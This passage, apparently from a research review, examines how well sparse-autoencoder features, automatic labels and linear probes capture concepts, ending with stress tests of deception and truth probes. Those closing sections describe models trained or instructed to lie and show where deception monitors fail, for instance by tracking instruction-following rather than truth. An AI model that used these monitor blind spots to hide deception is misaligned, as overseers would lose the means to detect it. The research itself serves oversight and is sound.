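The choice of floor matters a great deal. Against the weakest one, the colour probe recovers a third of the headroom, so an overseer could reasonably have reported that the network partly represents colour. Probes are even harder to judge on real text, because nobody knows the ceiling and the wording often reveals the answer. Garg rechecked probes that other researchers had trained to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2's activations. The probes' accuracy was 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that only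 counted words and letter sequences in the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. With so little headroom, the probes' scores can't show whether the model represents these attributes.

### First letters in sparse autoencoders

Spelling offers a similar test for a real language model, because whether a token starts with "b" is as clear-cut as the colour of a disc. Here, though, researchers know only the correct answer for each token and still have to discover how the model codes it.

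*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also compares concepts and features as sets of inputs, and defines three degrees of success. A feature *detects* a concept if it is active on all the concept's examples. Detection alone means little, because a feature that was always active would detect every concept. A feature *separates* a concept if it detects it and is inactive on every other input in the data. *Approximation* is stricter, because it also counts disagreements on possible activations that the data don't include.

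The framework also shows when separation is impossible. In a ReLU SAE, the basic type, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so one feature can separate a concept only if a flat boundary can divide all its examples from everything else. Requiring several features to be active at once selects a region with more sides, but the region can't have holes or dents. If a non-example lies between the concept's examples, any such region that contains all the examples also contains the non-example. An SAE may then have no feature or combination of features for a concept, even though the model's activations carry the information.

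Zhang and colleagues tested 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, on about 169,000 tokens. For each SAE and each letter, they took the features active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. The chosen feature roughly matched the letter in only 5% of the 936 SAE-letter pairs. In another 55%, it was active on nearly all the tokens starting with the letter (median recall 0.97), but it was active on 2.7 times as many tokens in total, so its precision was only about 0.36. Choosing the feature with the best F1 instead also gave a match in 5% of pairs.

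The extra tokens often have the letter in second place. A letter's feature was active on 25–90% of tokens with the letter in second place, but on only 3–27% of tokens with it in neither of the first two places. The researchers describe the features' concept as roughly "the letter near the start". Even this is loose, since the feature for "b" is also active on "getBean" and "listBox". They compared several descriptions, including rules written by a language model, and none had a median F1 above 0.65. An easier test would have hidden this problem, since one rule for "b" scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

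Much of this mismatch seems to come from the SAEs. All 36 were applied to the same model, Gemma, so differences between their results can't come from how it represents spelling. In Top-K SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features on each token, 9% of letters matched, compared with only 2% in ReLU SAEs. Results also varied with the number of active features. In a Top-K SAE with about 65,000 features, 40 of them active per token, features for only some of a letter's tokens often replaced the feature for the whole letter. With 160 active, the two kinds usually appeared together. With 640, the main feature for a letter was active on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters.

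An SAE can divide a concept. In a smaller SAE, for example, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with "s". On 306 of them, the SAE instead used a feature for the sequence "st", which also responds to "isStatic". The two features overlap, but neither is a special case of the other.

A probe on the activations identified the first letter 97% of the time for tokens that started with the right letter and activated one of the overly broad features, so the information was there for an SAE to isolate. For tokens that started with the right letter but didn't activate these features, the probe was right only 36% of the time. Many of those tokens were non-English, such as Indonesian verbs starting with "ber-", and the model seems to encode their first letter weakly. But they make up only about 3% of a letter's tokens, so they can't explain why the features are nearly three times too large.

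Features and human concepts match better when one starts with the features and looks for words. Some features fell under broader ones, as those for Reuters and CNN did under a feature for news media. When the broader feature in such a pair was active on under 1% of tokens, its description named a more general kind of thing in 70% of cases. Starting instead from human concepts, Zhang and colleagues took 58,104 cases of one concept inside another, such as "starts with st" inside "starts with s", and found that the corresponding features were nested in only 0.8%. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because a language model can write a description for any set of tokens, while an SAE offers only the features it has. Overseers face the same imbalance, since they can usually find words for a feature but can't count on finding a feature for each item in a rubric.

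The study used isolated tokens and thresholds set by hand, so it can't say how well SAEs capture concepts that depend on context.

### Chess concepts that people had to learn

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can detect many human chess concepts in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people didn't already have. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is the published version of the study that Hewitt and colleagues describe.

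They represented a concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's activations, which assumes that the network stores it linearly. The search had three stages.

1. *Candidates.* They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers looked for a v with few non-zero entries such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ is the activation along the continuation AlphaZero chose and z⁻ the activation along a worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.
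2. *Teachability.* They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. Before training, this student chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. *Novelty.* They tried to reconstruct v from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations on grandmaster games, and again from those on its own games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction for every number of directions they tried. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

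Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. The researchers then tested 13 concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player studied three or four concepts and solved four puzzles for each. The player then saw AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
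|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' total score went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One of the concepts is an example of an idea that players have no word for. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, retreats the bishop, and later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop because the pawn move has weakened the enemy king. In another puzzle for the same concept, it repositions its queen to prepare an unusual pawn sacrifice. The players know each of these ideas from other situations, but AlphaZero combines them in a new way, and the researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the examples have in common. The players weren't given a name for any concept, so they had to learn from examples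 alone.

The human part of the study is weak evidence that the players learned these particular concepts. Only four players took part, each studied a different set of concepts, and the second batch of puzzles may have been easier. More importantly, no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues raise. The researchers did make a similar comparison for the AI students, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions. The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with games that people played, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely use could pass as new.

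### Why there is no rate for large models

These cases show that a trained network can use a different coding from the one an expert would try first, and that researchers can sometimes find it. None of them provides a rate that applies to a model such as Claude or Gemini. This is clearest for the chess concepts, because the filters kept only those that were both new and learnable. The first filter would have removed any concept too strange for the student network to learn, along with the noise, so the 97.6% doesn't measure how many such concepts AlphaZero has. The 5% for letters is a real rate, but it covers only 26 spelling concepts in one model's SAEs. Adding more SAEs from that model would make the figure more precise but wouldn't add evidence about other concepts or models.

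Othello-GPT's training differed from a language model's. The same rule applies to both players, so ignoring colour made the task simpler, and its training data contained no sentences calling a disc black. Training on human text might make mismatches rarer in language models than the Othello case suggests. But deception and power-seeking have much vaguer boundaries than the colour of a disc, and no program can compute the right answer for every transcript.

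Detection is also harder in a large model. In Othello, the alternative coding was simple enough to state in three words, and researchers could train the same kind of probe on both sets of labels. For a concept such as deception, an overseer would have to think of plausible alternative codings before any method for comparing them could help.

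## Audits of automatic feature labels

There is no list of correct labels for a language model's features, but anyone with access to the model can test a label by writing a text that it covers, or one that it excludes, and checking whether the feature responds. Such audits have found many errors, some of which come from the example texts, the scoring method or the SAE itself rather than from the labeller.

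### How a familiar word replaces the boundary

Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced automatic labelling for single neurons. *Semantic Regexes* describes a version of their method that is still in use. An explainer model receives the five texts that activate a neuron most strongly, with the neuron's activation on each token, and completes the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". A second model then receives only the label and predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each token. The label's simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

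Since then, researchers have largely moved from neurons to SAE features, and some now sample texts from the whole range of activation strengths. They have also added simpler scores called detection and fuzzing. Detection is the text-by-text test that Paulo and colleagues used. In fuzzing, the scorer model decides whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate the feature. But researchers still choose texts, write a label and score it, and any of these steps can favor a familiar word over an exact description of what activates the feature.

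The choice of texts matters because the explainer labels a feature using only the examples it is given. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested automatic labels for SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. One label was "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but the feature also responded strongly to text about a photographer setting the exposure for a sunset. The error could have occurred because the sample contained no texts about cameras, or because the explainer ignored the ones it was given.

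An automatic label can also describe a meaning when the feature actually detects a pattern of letters. A feature labeled "references to coffee" was active on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin", because it detects the token "coff". Another, labeled as being about Morocco, was active on "morsel" and "morals". These labels put the features' boundaries in the wrong place, but the correct boundaries are easy to describe in English. A wrong label therefore doesn't always mean that the model's concepts differ from human ones.

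Scoring can miss such errors because few random texts contain a counterexample, such as a mention of a coffin. It missed the error in the label of Huang and colleagues' "2000" neuron for the same reason.

Features that respond to a single word can be used to estimate how often labels omit that word. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 364 features in GPT-2 Small whose strongest activations were dominated by one word and its variants. On Neuronpedia, a public website for sparse autoencoder features, 64% of these features' labels contained the word. The share ranged from 52% to 81% under looser and stricter definitions of a single-word feature. Some of the other labels may be correct paraphrases, but an overseer who searched Neuronpedia for such a feature by its word would fail to find it about a third of the time.

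### Checking labels in pairs

Some label errors become visible only when someone compares two features. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for checking labels and tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Three language models each wrote a label for every feature, and each label received three scores. Three SAE experts then used the tool for about two hours each. They compared pairs of features with similar directions, judged whether the labels of the remaining features fitted the activating texts, and decided what had gone wrong when a label didn't fit. A classifier trained on each expert's judgments then sorted the features that expert hadn't examined.

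In one pair, one feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other was active only on "state". Each label accurately described its own feature's texts. The expert had to read the two sets of texts together to notice that the first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". This is a shifted boundary, but the SAE probably created it, as with the gaps in the first-letter features. Such splits were rare, although by default the tool only offered pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.40.

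| Verdict, as a share of all features | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fit | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Activating texts have no coherent pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Labels miss shared wording | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Labels miss shared context | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Taken at face value, the percentages in the table show that the labels fit only about half the features, but the explainers are at fault in just 5–9% of cases, where a better label could correct a shifted boundary. However, the classifiers assigned over 99% of the verdicts, and they weren't very accurate. Kim and colleagues compared the verdicts with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had judged with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers' average F1 across the categories was only 0.23 to 0.29, compared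 with 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts. The classifiers may do better on ordinary features, because the reference set contains many ambiguous ones that the tool had selected for human attention, but the percentages are still rough.

Automatic scores could not replace the experts. A rule that used only the tool's default thresholds and scores classified 58% of the features that had no coherent pattern as being well explained.

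Kim and colleagues attribute these incoherent features to the SAE. That may be right for most of them, but a feature that tracks something people have no word for would also look incoherent. The AlphaZero puzzles had no obvious common theme either, yet a student network learned from them. People can also overlook patterns they have words for. One expert rejected the label "missing" after finding few matches, then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The 43–46% therefore probably includes some features that people lack a word for, but nobody knows how many.

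Ronge and colleagues compared five features in the same layer of Llama whose labels all mention coffee or cafés. For each label, they chose ten terms that fitted it especially well, such as "WiFi" for café culture. If the labels captured the differences between the features, each set of terms should have activated the matching feature most. This happened for only two of the five sets.

The test put features that depend on context at a disadvantage, because most of the terms were presented without context. For example, the feature for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is inactive on "coffee" alone. It activates mainly on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" in "cup of poison". Its label is still wrong, because the feature doesn't depend on which drink is mentioned. Another label mentioned climate change, but the feature was active on over 96% of tokens.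 Ronge and colleagues selected their examples to show what can go wrong, so the examples don't give an error rate. They also found labels that fitted well, including ones for sadness and for making lists.

### Features that stay silent

The coffee feature activates on too many texts, but a feature can also fail to activate on texts similar to those that activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model 15 short texts that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The prompt left out the feature's automatic label, so a bad label couldn't affect the result. In early trials, including the label had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

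The test was applied to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those activated on at most a fifth. To check that the new texts were similar to each feature's examples, human raters compared them without knowing where the texts came from. The raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

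These features have shifted boundaries, covering less than the concept people see in their examples. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific feature responds instead, as the "st" feature did for some tokens starting with "s". Anyone who monitors only the broader feature will miss the texts where this happens. Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, so adding features to capture more distinctions may make existing features miss more examples of their concepts.

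The 6% comes from a selective sample. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features but kept only the 2,061 that were common enough and still responded when their texts were shortened. They note that this selection may favour simpler features.

### When the vocabulary lacks the right word

For image models, researchers can choose exactly which words the labeller can use. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, labelled neurons with combinations of concepts such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". An algorithm chooses the combination whose regions in the images best overlap the regions where the neuron is active. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two sets of regions share divided by the total area they cover.

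In the usual method, people mark where each concept appears in images. La Rosa and Gilpin had a segmentation model mark the same list of concepts automatically, then compared the labels the two methods gave to 512 neurons in a scene classifier. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges. From weakest to strongest, the two methods agreed on 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of concepts, so at the strongest activations nearly half the concepts depended on whether people or the model had marked the images. Both methods' labels fit the neurons poorly, with an average IoU (intersection over union) of 0.070 for human markings and 0.079 for automatic ones.

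The disagreements had several causes. Sometimes the segmentation model misapplied a concept, for example by marking vertical tanks as arcade machines. In another case, one method labeled a neuron "CD player" and the other labeled it "video player". The neuron probably detects media players in general, which would make both labels too narrow. Other neurons detected things that weren't on the list of labels. One seemed to respond to shop windows, but the closest available label was "trade name".

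A badly chosen vocabulary can produce absurd labels. When the researchers labelled a bird classifier using annotated pictures of everyday scenes, its neurons received labels such as "pool table" and "car". People rated these labels 1.5 out of 5 for relevance on average, compared with 4.3 for labels based on bird pictures and a vocabulary of species, colours and body parts. The format of the labels gave no sign that the right words were missing. Language models can label features with any English word, which makes such gaps less likely but doesn't rule them out.

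### What a high score is worth

A good label can still get a bad score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested about 250 features at a time in two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, varying the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the explainer model and the wording of the label. On Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Rewording the labels made little difference to simulation or detection scores but a large difference to fuzzing scores.

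Much of this instability was not visible in the averages. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But the ten best-scoring features on one random draw of texts overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. Some changes between collections may be real, because a feature can behave differently on computer code than on an encyclopedia. But a new random draw from the same collection doesn't change the feature, so instability between draws comes from the measurement and is closer to misapplication than to a concept mismatch. A single score of 0.9 for a "deception" feature is therefore weak evidence for the label until someone repeats the test with new texts.

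Audits can also test whether labels score highly even when the subject model has learned nothing. Researchers can train an SAE on a transformer with random weights, label the features and compare their scores with those from a trained transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that Heap and colleagues (2026) found similar average scores for random and trained transformers in several of the settings they tested.

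Even a network with random weights gives different tokens different activations, so an SAE could find a feature that responds to "coffee", and an explainer could label it correctly.

The labels in such a network may therefore be accurate, but the result means that high average scores can't show that a model has learned the concepts in the labels. This problem can arise even when every label fits its feature perfectly, so it is separate from misapplication, shifted boundaries and missing terms. An overseer can check for it by running the same pipeline on an untrained copy of the model. The result doesn't show that trained models lack concepts, because two sets of features can have the same average score and respond to quite different things.

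### What triggers a feature and what it causes

Labels based on activating texts describe what triggers a feature, but an overseer often wants to know what the feature makes the model do. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied these effects without using any texts, by comparing each feature's direction with the model's output weights to find the ten tokens the feature promotes most. They counted a feature's effect as coherent if these tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if the effect was concentrated on few tokens.

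On average, 24% of the features in a layer of Gemma 2 2B met these criteria, and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. The thresholds were the median values in one chosen layer, so the percentages partly reflect that choice. In 88–100% of pairs tested in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing one of these features changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature did, which supports the classification. Some of the other features may still affect what later layers attend to, which a list of promoted tokens can't show.

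*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feature has the same effect in different contexts. They removed one feature at a time from Gemma 2 2B and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a feature had the same effect each time, these changes would point in the same direction. They used three types of SAE and examined features involved in recalling which country a city is in.

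| Type of SAE | Features with enough data | One consistent direction | Some simpler structure, such as a few directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

The table shows that a label such as "France" is a poor predictor of what will happen when someone removes the feature. It doesn't prove that the remaining features have chaotic effects, because for many of them the method couldn't identify any pattern.

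The same researchers studied 239 features involved in copying words or following rules given in the prompt. Only three had one consistent direction. This isn't surprising, because a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another should promote different tokens each time. Removing nine of these features together still cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. A good label for such a feature would have to name an operation, such as copying, rather than list the words it copies.

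Even the direction of an effect can be hard to predict from activations. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied the statistics that researchers use to find features for a task. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that one method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but their broader tests gave similar results. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, predictions from linear probes had the right sign for only 17–35% of the removals that had any effect. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in an activation would change the output, had the right sign for 91–97%.

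These probes read only the last token position, so they predict no change when a feature is active only earlier. Their low figures therefore don't necessarily mean that they usually predict the opposite effect. The study didn't test text labels, but those are also based on when a feature is active.

The choice of SAE also matters. Cho and colleagues removed features for single words and found that this lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of the 208 layers they tested. With one family of SAEs, however, the word nearly always recovered most of its rank, while with other SAEs on the same model it didn't. When a label correctly describes what triggers a feature, the mistake is therefore the overseer's, in reading it as a prediction about behaviour. The feature's effects may cover different cases from its trigger, or may have no short description.

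### Repairs and what they fix

One way to repair a shifted boundary is to look for counterexamples. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe work by Ma and colleagues (2025) that revises labels in this way. For the feature labelled "references to coffee", a sentence about a coffin would force the explainer to reconsider the label. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as well supported only if it passes tests with hard negatives and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. However, a person or a model has to come up with the counterexamples. An expert who used DECODE wanted to type in new texts to look for them, because the fixed examples couldn't answer every question.

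To make labels less ambiguous, *Semantic Regexes* replaces ordinary sentences with a small formal language. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, and a "field" matches anything in a category. Labels can also specify a context or a sequence. A label therefore has to show whether a feature responds to the letters "coff" or to the topic of coffee.

Formal labels mainly improve clarity. On 100 features per layer from three sets of SAEs, they were about as accurate as natural-language labels. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two natural-language methods. However, the explainer can still choose the wrong category. The formal language also can't express a distinction that nobody has recognised, because its designers developed it by examining thousands of features and adding elements for the patterns they noticed.

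Output-based labels address the gap between what activates a feature and what the feature does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) show the explainer the tokens that a feature promotes as well as the texts that activate it. Liu and Deng's results suggest that this will help most with the roughly one quarter of Gemma features that promote a coherent group of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of such features was near zero in the early layers but over 50% in the last one, so the benefit probably also depends on the layer. For features that copy or route information, an output-based label may be no better than a list of unrelated words.

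When the vocabulary lacks a concept needed to label a neuron, the concept has to be added. La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts for the shop-window neuron, and the algorithm included them in a new label that fitted better than the old one, which had an IoU of 0.093. The algorithm keeps an added concept only if it improves the fit, so adding a wrong concept doesn't make the label worse. But a person first had to look at the images and recognise a shop window.

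## Stress tests of probes for truth and deception

Researchers name a probe before training it, whereas they name an SAE feature after it is learned. But several different concepts may separate the probe's two groups of training examples equally well. Researchers have tested for this problem most thoroughly in probes for truth and deception, and many of those probes track something other than the concept they are named for.

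### How the examples define the concept

One common way to build a deception probe is to give a model the same statement under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researcher supplies the start of a response, such as "The blue whale is the", and records the activations before the sentence is complete. The words of the response are identical in both cases, so the probe can only learn the difference the instructions make.

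In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes like this on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, about twelve times as much as the other three factors combined. On Llama 3.3 70B, they explained 71.0%. A sentence or two of instructions therefore largely determines what a "deception" probe detects.

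Most of these studies measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of the concept higher than a random example without it. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the groups well but ranks them in the wrong order.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses a simple game to show how a truth probe can end up in the wrong order. A prompt tells the model a secret value, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. This gives four cases:

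| | Secret value is 1 | Secret value is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| User is an ally | Truth 1, prescribed answer 1 | Truth 0, prescribed answer 0 |
| User is a rival | Truth 1, prescribed answer 0 | Truth 0, prescribed answer 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model has no reason to lie. The true answer is always the prescribed answer in these conversations, so the training data would be identical for a probe of the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Adding conversations with rivals separates the two concepts, because their labels are always opposite in those conversations.

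Jayabahu rewarded a copy of Gemma 2 9B for playing this way until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival conversations. The prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth there, so the probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for truth on the same activations. It couldn't have achieved this by combining the prescribed answer with the user's role, because a linear probe can't compute truth from those two signals, just as one couldn't compute disc colour in Othello. An overseer who saw only the 0.006 might therefore wrongly conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

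The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may have just read a copy of the value stated in the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both roles then performed at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, the model lied less reliably in that version.

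Aliased training data don't always produce the wrong probe. Using Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained under one system prompt with a probe trained under another. Both were right on every held-out ally conversation, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The researcher could not have learned which probe would fail on rivals by testing them only on allies.

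### Role-play and obedience

Real training sets contain more than two concepts that a probe could learn. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight earlier probes had picked up some of the others. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

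Most of the probes separated true answers from false ones well. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the test with both answers placed after the persona prompt. They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with another concept:

- *Likelihood.* Earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer the more probable one.
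- *Persona belief.* The model plays a character who privately believes something false but has no instruction to say it.
- *Compliance.* The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer breaks the instruction, "(13)", and the wrong one follows it, "[11]".

The table gives the AUROC of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC of 1 means that the probe ranks every true answer above every false one.

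| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
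| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' own training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on compliance, so they seem to respond at least partly to whether the model is following instructions. The exception scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on persona belief.

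The researchers trained their own probe on simple true and false statements and on questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. They included both the right and the wrong answer to those questions and labelled each answer as true or false. These examples serve the same purpose as the rival conversations in Jayabahu's game. The perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since the training set was designed to remove those confusions. The persona results are more impressive because the probe scored at least 0.900 in all three models without training on personas.

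Most of the earlier failures therefore look like misapplication rather than concept mismatch. Llama's activations contained a distinction close to the overseer's "true", and a probe trained on a better dataset detected it. But probes probably have other undiscovered confusions. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three conflict tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

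### What control tasks can detect

The best-known check on probes wouldn't have caught these errors. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* because a probe might learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the model. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these assignments, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

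A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two did almost equally well on the real task, but the second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe could learn nearly any assignment of labels. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

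Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, because both affect how easily the probe can memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the model being probed had random weights.

More importantly, a control task can only detect memorisation. Activations can carry information about whether a response follows instructions, so a "truth" probe that actually detects compliance could have high selectivity without memorising anything. Detecting that error requires examples in which a true response breaks instructions or a false one follows them. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to check whether a model has seen a benchmark in training, adds a second control that works like Garg's floors. This control is the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two groups of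 texts.

### Information the model carries but doesn't use

A probe that reads the intended concept may still be reading information that the model doesn't use, as the Othello experiments showed. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a property that didn't help with the task the model had learned.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, then tested whether the model uses the information a truth probe reads from its activations. They used an SAE to break the activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in each would shift the model between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

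Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13–27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When they ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with shared features changing 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but less than their importance to the probe would suggest. Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct.

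Jayabahu found a starker difference in the Gemma model that always lied to rivals. The probe trained on both roles identified the truth perfectly, but adding its direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the parts of the image containing objects influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the same parts, but changing them did not affect the answer. A monitor that only needs a warning sign can use information that the model ignores. But an overseer who says that the model treats a statement as false needs evidence that the signal affects the model's behavior.

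### Different kinds of lie

A model may also have no single distinction that corresponds to "deception". Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose on separate examples, reached 0.721. Using the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they chose those probes after seeing the test results, so this figure overstates the benefit of specialised probes. Probes trained on a dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

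*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared probes trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. No single type was the best training data for every test, and a mixture of all three was never the best. In one test, the model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous. Most probes on Mistral Small 24B scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on this test, meaning they usually ranked the lies as more honest than the honest answers. A probe trained on examples from that test scored about 0.95.

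Denying hazardous knowledge is roughly what safety training encourages, so a probe that doesn't distinguish honesty from compliance would make this error. That explanation is untested, and the reversal isn't universal. On Gemma 2 27B, the corresponding scores were 0.35 to 0.54, much closer to guessing.

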